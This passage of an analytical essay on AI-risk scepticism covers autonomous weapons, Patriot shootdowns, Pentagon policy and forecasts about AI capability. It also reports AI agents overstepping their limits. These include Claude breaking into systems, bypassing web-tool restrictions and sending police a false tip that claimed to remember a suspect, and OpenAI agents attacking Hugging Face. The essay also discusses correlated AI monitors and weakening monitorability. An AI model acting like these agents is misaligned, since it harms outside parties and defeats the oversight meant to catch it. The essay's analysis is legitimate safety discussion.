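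Some of these accidents have also been harder to detect than a taxi crash would be. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic described happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August, seven months later. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found no further cases as serious as the four. This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins are rare in Anthropic's own work, although the review relied on one Claude model to judge what others did.

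Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes later cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

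During a company's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was slight, but the police had no way of knowing that the tip came from a machine being tested.

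The response looks a lot like Waymo's in November. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute had already paused its riskiest hacking tests after Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during one of them. The institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. It could resume most of its testing by October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). Engineers do correct their mistakes, including mistakes in the tests themselves. But in each of these cases the correction came after the harm, and it was enough because the harm was small.

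Outside testers might catch more if they started earlier. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it is not neutral, but its point about timing is correct.

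### Normal accidents

Better testing may not be enough for some machines. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that operators have no time to work out what is going wrong. Testing each part separately won't reveal the dangerous combinations, and every added safety device is another part whose faults can combine with the rest.

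A driverless taxi is complex, but a crash usually involves only a few people and doesn't set off crashes elsewhere in the city. The taxis do share software, so one fault can affect many of them, as when several had the same kind of trouble on the freeway. AI agents fit Perrow's description better, because thousands of copies of one model can work at once, exchange messages and act faster than people can read.

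Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to monitoring, one of the main safeguards for agents. Developers now typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same things, 10% still get through, and the second monitor only makes people more confident. Monitors may also catch less in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

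Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign some technologies or give them up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) accepts that such accidents are inevitable but concludes, more hopefully, that society can decide an occasional accident is preferable to rebuilding a technology from scratch, and that people learn from accidents how to prevent worse ones. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. That accident led to the first emergency response team for computer security.

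The example is encouraging, but the team began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The essay warns that people won't have that long with AI. Learning from accidents also requires surviving the early ones. Aviation supports the hopeful view, because aircraft have become extremely safe despite being complex and tightly coupled. But that took decades of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people.

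### Pressure to release and pressure to wait

Testing takes time, and a company that spends longer on it may lose customers to a rival. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in automatic tests, and a small group of users had liked it in a trial, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI later admitted that it had released the update anyway because of the trial results. The episode supports both sides, because OpenAI tested the update and withdrew it within days, but also released it despite a warning.

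Sceptics reply that liability and regulation discourage companies from releasing unsafe machines, and driverless cars are an example. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the accident. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, has a better safety record and is still in business.

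Cruise faced consequences for its failure because the victim was easy to identify, the company's name was on the car, and the state could take away its permits. These conditions often don't hold for AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing for certain who was behind it.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that this gap in the law deserves more attention than fears of machines going rogue. She thinks the July incident shows ordinary firms cutting corners. She writes that OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability for the harm. She accuses the company of describing its negligence as a sign of how powerful its models are. Her explanation is compatible with that of researchers who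 worry about rogue machines, since a company's carelessness and a model that exploits it can both contribute to an accident.

It weakens the argument from engineering, though, because Pinker relied on companies being careful. Klonick would make them careful through compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how they contain and test their models, and liability for harm to outsiders. Since 2014, California has required companies to hold a permit even to test self-driving cars on its public roads. Klonick points out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't cover what companies do with their models in-house.

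## The argument that armed robots will stay under command

Armies have a better reason than most companies to be careful, because a weapon that fails to follow commands may kill their own soldiers. Many sceptics therefore expect armed robots to stay under command, and think the danger comes from the people who order their use.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador say people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight World War III. But they argue that even then the robots "will remain under our command", and people would have only themselves to blame.

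Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger or fear, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks every planned attack and blocks any that would break the laws of war.

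One of Arkin's examples is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. He thinks people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and that a machine need not do so.

He doesn't claim that such robots are ready, and has supported a moratorium until they can do better than soldiers. His argument differs from LeCun and Zador's in that a robot with an ethical governor would be safer partly because it would sometimes refuse an order.

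### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with radars, computers and missile launchers. Its computer identifies threats, and either the crew decides whether to fire or the system fires automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry, from which one can reconstruct what happened:

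1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.
2. The battery sent out a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
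3. The crew saw a symbol showing a missile coming straight at them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.
4. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, instantly.

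The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry led to recommendations that included having every aircraft test its identification signal with a controller after take-off and modifying the Tornado to trigger a cockpit warning if the signal failed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

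This supports LeCun and Zador in one respect, because people wrote the criteria, trained the crew and fired the missile. The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them". But nobody in command wanted to attack a British aircraft. The system had no motive of its own and stayed under command throughout, yet it helped to kill the wrong people. Blame is also hard to assign, because the crew had followed their rules and the inquiry listed eight groups of contributing factors.

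This battery had a crew, and its main job was to protect ground troops from missiles. Arkin could reply that a robot would have waited because it has no need to defend itself, but that would be true only of a robot on its own.

### The Navy jet

On April 2 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to a military summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack "to launch status", and two interceptors were then launched. The summary gives no reason for the misidentification.

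Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the order was only to make the launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were ready, without anyone deciding that it should. If so, the weapon was under command in the sense that it followed its settings, but the people in charge had not understood what their order would do.

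Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it fired at, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Its defenders can point out that a crew could hardly have done that without automation. But two of the 11 targets it destroyed, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 missions. Even that low error rate produced a bad result because there were thousands of times as many friendly flights as enemy missiles.

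The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### The same mistake in many weapons

Scharre worries more about an army having many copies of a more autonomous weapon. Machines with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in a situation that two soldiers may judge differently.

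Suppose 50 batteries each see a friendly aircraft making the same unusual descent. If each crew has an independent 2% chance of misjudging it, the crews will make one mistake on average, and the chance of more than five is about 1 in 2,000. If the crews instead follow their computers, and the shared software has a 2% chance of misclassifying the descent, there is a 2% chance that all 50 batteries fire. The average is still one mistake, so an army that looked only at the average would think the two arrangements equally safe.

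The events of 2003 only partly fit this worry. The computer may not have made the same error twice, since Patriot misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, while Scharre describes the false target in White's case as a ballistic missile. White's case does show how agreement between similar machines can mislead people. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile, which must have looked like confirmation even though both were the same kind of system.

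Engineers can correct a fault in every copy of a robot at once, as they can with Waymo's cars. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and in a war the other copies may be firing in the meantime.

### Escalation between opposing machines

Scharre also worries that automated weapons on opposite sides could react to each other. He compares this to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped push US share prices down about 9% within minutes, before most recovered. Exchanges now pause trading when prices move too fast. Two armies have no higher authority that can stop them in the same way, so Scharre fears a "flash war" that neither government intended.

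A harmless case from 2011 shows how this could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.2706 times the first one's, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and would have had to buy a copy to resell. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23.7 million before anyone noticed. From a starting price of $100, that takes about 52 rounds. The programs changed their prices roughly once a day, but at one round per second the same rise would have taken less than a minute.

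To stop the rise on its own, the first seller would have had to undercut the other by more than 21%. Likewise, an army whose drones answer every attack with slightly less force than they met may still be drawn into escalation if the enemy's drones answer with much more. Designers can test their own weapons, but not how those weapons will interact with an enemy's secret ones.

A small exchange of this kind took place in 2003 between two weapons on the same side. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, who thought the radar was Iraqi, fired a missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

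There is little evidence about escalation on a larger scale. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame. But a single game among players who know that nobody will die is a weak guide to what governments would do. No flash war has happened, but armies have had few chances to start one because people still choose most targets.

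### Autonomous targeting in current wars

It is hard to tell how much that is changing, because many accounts come from companies that sell the weapons or from an army describing its enemy's weapons.

The best-documented use, apart from air defence, is in attack drones in Ukraine. An operator picks a target on a video screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so these are not autonomous weapons. But the figures show why armies want software that works without a radio link, even though a drone that has lost its link can't receive new orders.

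Claims that drones choose their own targets are less secure:

- In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. That is a maker's statement about its own product.
- In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. It had captured parts to examine, but they show what a drone can do better than what it did in a particular attack.
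- In 2021 a UN panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without an operator, and the maker said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. It distinguishes these weapons from other military AI, which reports have linked to civilian harm in US operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza.

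The most detailed account from Gaza comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, people were formally in charge of every attack but had even less time than the Patriot crew to notice a mistake.

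None of these accounts describes a weapon that rebelled or pursued a goal of its own. They support the sceptics' view that people decide to use such weapons, but they are much weaker evidence that those people stay in control of whom the weapons kill.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which covers both Patriot shootdowns. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could cause one. The directive defines this as reducing the risk to an acceptable level,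 since a weapon that never fired would have no such risk.

The Pentagon's directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which need no operator's consent for each attack. Many people wrongly believe that it requires a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who said so in 2021 and calls him "simply wrong". The Pentagon has encouraged the confusion. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

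Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's usual work appears to fit that exemption, though equipment can have people inside, as the Tornado had two. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

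The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. This gap matters now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers without being told to.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Even good rules work only if people follow them, and a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that, according to officials, Pentagon weapons and projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

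### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how they use it. A week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies if it cut back testing or human judgement. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

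Meanwhile the department is preparing to use many more such machines. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to reach its first stage of readiness by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

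The June order also bears on the sceptics' claim that armies will insist on obedient machines. It directs the armed forces to adapt commercial AI and to get the most advanced models "without delay". Those models must have steerability, which the order defines as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards chosen objectives. AI companies are still trying to achieve this, so an army may not get all the obedience its contracts require. In July, OpenAI's agents worked around an explicit restriction.

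A supplier may also doubt that its product is suitable. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The June order also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or restrict its use. This makes military sense, because a supplier should not be able to switch off an army's equipment during a war, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on how the armed forces use these models.

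### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

Talks made some progress before this year's review conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

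The conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the outcome as a minimal consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the members will keep talking until 2028.

Governments that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, although many other countries gave up the weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do less to prevent escalation if the countries with the largest armies didn't join, because escalation depends on how both sides' machines behave.

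Its effect on accidents would depend on what it required. A rule that a person must approve each attack might have saved White, if Scharre is right that nobody decided to fire. It would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because a person approved that attack, with about a minute to decide and no way to see that the computer was wrong.

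## The argument that machines are not capable enough

In 2003 the computers in Patriot batteries misidentified friendly jets as missiles. Such errors can kill people, but they also suggest that machines are nowhere near clever enough to fight humanity, and many sceptics base their argument on this.

Ng, Brooks and LeCun mostly argue that machines are not capable enough yet. This is a forecast, so readers can check it against what has happened since. Pinker goes further, arguing that it makes no sense to ask when a machine will exceed human intelligence, because intelligence is not a single quantity.

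### The sceptics' forecasts

Ng made his comparison with overpopulation on Mars in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015. He repeated it at a conference a year later, as reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). Pinker's statements come from his 2018 article in Popular Science. Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score himself every year until 2050. His mid-2026 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gave early verdicts on several that were due by 2028. The table also includes some of LeCun's statements about language models.

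| Who and when | Statement | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015 | An AI that turns evil may be hundreds or thousands of years away | Too early to score, but AI has advanced much faster than he expected |
| Pinker, 2018 | As far as he knows, no projects to build general AI exist | Wrong at the time |
| Pinker, 2018 | Each AI system is an "idiot savant" | Fair at the time, wrong about today's language models |
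| Pinker, 2018 | Driverless cars are not ready for city streets | Right at the time, now out of date |
| Pinker, 2018 | Driving is easier to automate than unloading a dishwasher | Right so far |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Wrong, unless help from remote staff disqualifies Waymo |
| Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
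| Brooks, 2018 | No robot that can get around nearly any US home before 2026, even as a laboratory demonstration | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks before 2028 | Very likely right |
| Brooks, 2018 | Conversational systems with long-term context in use by 2025 | Too optimistic, in his own view |
| LeCun, 2023 | Language models go wrong more and more as their answers get longer, and only a major redesign could fix this | Wrong in practice, though he could call later changes a redesign |
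| LeCun, 2025 | Language models are not good at solving new problems | Wrong about today's systems |
| LeCun, 2025 | Scaling up language models alone will not produce human-level AI | Unsettled |

The statements about physical work have mostly held up, while those about language and reasoning have aged badly.

Brooks has the best record, partly because most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and these come true even if it takes another century. He acknowledges this about his Mars forecasts, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". He also sometimes grades himself generously. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as a hit, although they are a form of deep learning.

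Enthusiasts' forecasts have been much less accurate. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives and others had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 have passed, and Brooks judges that none of those forecasts came true.

Ng's comparison is hard to judge because he gave no date, but he argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that the field needed new ideas. One of the most important came in June 2017, when Google researchers published the design on which today's language models are based.

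Ng's comparison also assumes that dangerous machines were as far off as overpopulation on Mars, which was the question in dispute. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars is absurd because several other things would have to happen first, as a commenter pointed out at the time in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Ng's advice that working on the problem was not yet productive is clearly out of date, since researchers can now test real models for cheating or resistance to shutdown.

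Pinker's claim about general AI was wrong when he made it. In November 2017 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had counted 45 projects to build general AI. Pinker doubted that such a project would make commercial sense, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since built their businesses on models meant to do almost any kind of office work.

### Mathematics, software and security

LeCun gave a mathematical reason for his pessimism about language models in a talk in March 2023. A model writes one word fragment at a time. Suppose each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* fragments is correct is then

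P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 fragments is correct 37% of the time, but one of 10,000 fragments is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Long proofs and programs would almost never be correct.

The formula is right, but it assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, *e* falls to 0.00001 and the 10,000-fragment answer is correct about 90% of the time. A model can also try again. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and a program can identify a correct answer, 500 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.3% of the time.

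AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and software partly because computers can check its work. They can verify a formal proof line by line and run a program to see whether it works. Developers can use those checks as scores in reinforcement learning, and users can discard work that fails them.

On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, LeCun said that language models were good at retrieving what they had read but not at solving new problems. Twenty months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge guided the model at first, but then, he said, "Claude began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

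No one could have retrieved that proof, because it did not yet exist. It is also not an isolated success. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) mentions AI proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and of "problems of similar stature". When introducing Braverman's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked colleagues how a leading conference should adapt to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world".

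Language models are less impressive in day-to-day use. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) says he uses them to find references, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, but that they "still need considerable supervision". He gives a promising argument to two or three other models to criticise, then reads it critically himself. The models' errors are not independent, so their agreement doesn't prove that the argument is correct.

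SWE-bench is a standard test of how well models fix real faults in published programs. The best model solved about 2% of the problems in October 2023. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% of a smaller set that people had checked for fairness. That set is somewhat easier, but not enough to account for the difference. Even Brooks, who complains that ChatGPT once invented a set of Apple functions for him, wrote in January that coding assistants had made real progress.

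Security has the same advantage as mathematics and software, because an attacker soon finds out whether an attack has worked. By OpenAI's count, models have together solved 78% of the tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking in July.

LeCun can still defend a narrower claim. In a conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer pure language models. He calls this a primitive form of search, and thinks a better machine would search among abstract ideas instead of strings of words. The Language Log post *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his prediction that scaling up alone would fail. That prediction is similarly hard to test, because companies have added reinforcement learning, tools and automatic checks as well as scale.

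That defence protects his theory but offers little reassurance about the products, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not pure language models either.

### Driving and housework

LeCun's view of physical work has held up much better. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and any 10-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go. No machine learns either task that fast. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that when Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence.

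LeCun attributes the difference to prediction, which is harder for video than for text. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 possible word fragments, so it can give each one a probability. It could not do this for every possible video frame, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. LeCun therefore wants machines to ignore unpredictable details and learn a "world model", which predicts roughly what will happen after a given action. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build such systems, so he has a financial stake in the argument.

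In late November LeCun repeated that training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence, the Chinese news site Sina reported. He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much anyone learns from them, and people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent. Many leading models also train on images, so even if LeCun is right about text alone, his conclusion may not apply to them.

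Cars are the main exception to the slow progress in physical work, though Brooks disputes how much of an exception they are. He concedes that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest, and that it arrived eight years early. But he had meant cars that drive without any human help, and Waymo's can get guidance from remote staff. He says people in the field believe this happens every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure.

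A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed how much Waymo's cars relied on human help. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day and sent so many requests that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. A month earlier, outside Brooks's house, a Waymo car had tried three times to squeeze past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out, and Brooks stopped it by walking towards it.

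Brooks has a point about the definition, but a remote worker who suggests a route is not driving the car. A passenger in a taxi with an empty driver's seat would reasonably say that the 2032 forecast was too cautious.

Robots in homes have made much less progress. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's houses, but in mid-2026 he knew of no demonstration in which a robot coped with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of an ordinary home. He also hadn't seen a robot that could reliably help an elderly person out of bed or onto the toilet, or carry a parcel from a van through a front door. He described the homes in promotional videos of humanoid robots as film sets with wide, clear walkways.

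These are demanding standards. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not part of their training, but the robots ran on wheels and could not climb steps. Brooks also sells a competing machine, a wheeled warehouse robot, but some makers of humanoids agree with him. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said in December 2025 that his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

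A robot can't easily use the methods that worked for mathematics. A program can discard 499 bad proofs and lose almost nothing, but a robot that lifts a frail person out of bed has to get it right the first time. Practice in simulation helps only as far as the simulation matches the friction, weight and give of real objects.

### Intelligence as a collection of skills

Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a set of separate abilities, each with its own knowledge. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children. A computer may have some of these but not others, and it may also have some that people lack, such as the ability to simulate the climate. On this view, no machine can ever be superintelligent in general, because there is no general intelligence for it to have more of.

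LeCun agrees with part of this argument. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he denies that any intelligence can be fully general, including ours. If human intelligence were fully general, he says, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, if every continuation of a string of zeros and ones is equally likely, every method of guessing the next digit is right half the time. A method can do better only on problems with some pattern that suits it.

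The evidence for Pinker's view is mixed. Newport notes that the systems that drive cars or beat people at games have very little to do with language models, which fits the idea of separate gadgets. So does a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't drive. Pinker also said in 2018 that AI systems had little ability to solve problems they were not set up for, and that a program that had mastered a game would fail if the scoring rules changed. But one language model can now translate a contract, find the fault in a program and explain a joke, and its developers did not build a separate gadget for each task.

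A reader of Newport's essay gave a more specific counterexample. Early in 2026, the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, but by September they had solved it. Another reader replied that such tests measure contained knowledge, not raw intelligence. But the test consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, so a program that scores well on it is hardly as narrow and brittle as the programs of 2018.

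Pinker's conclusion about danger doesn't follow even if he is right about the structure of intelligence. He describes human intelligence as a contraption of gadgets, and it was enough for people to domesticate some animals and exterminate others. A machine with good enough gadgets for programming, persuasion and planning could do a lot of harm without being better than people at everything.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

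The writer Richard Hanania made a related argument in an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. He accepted that machines may become much more intelligent but doubted that this would make them much more powerful. The article led to an exchange of emails with Pinker, in which Hanania suggested that debates about the *g* factor had encouraged people to imagine intelligence as one real quantity on a linear scale that covers all species and machines.

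People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the *g* factor is a statistical measure of what their scores have in common. This finding about people doesn't imply that a mouse, a professor and a computer can all be placed on the same scale. But this removes only one reason to expect unlimited gains in machine intelligence, and it doesn't show where the gains would stop.

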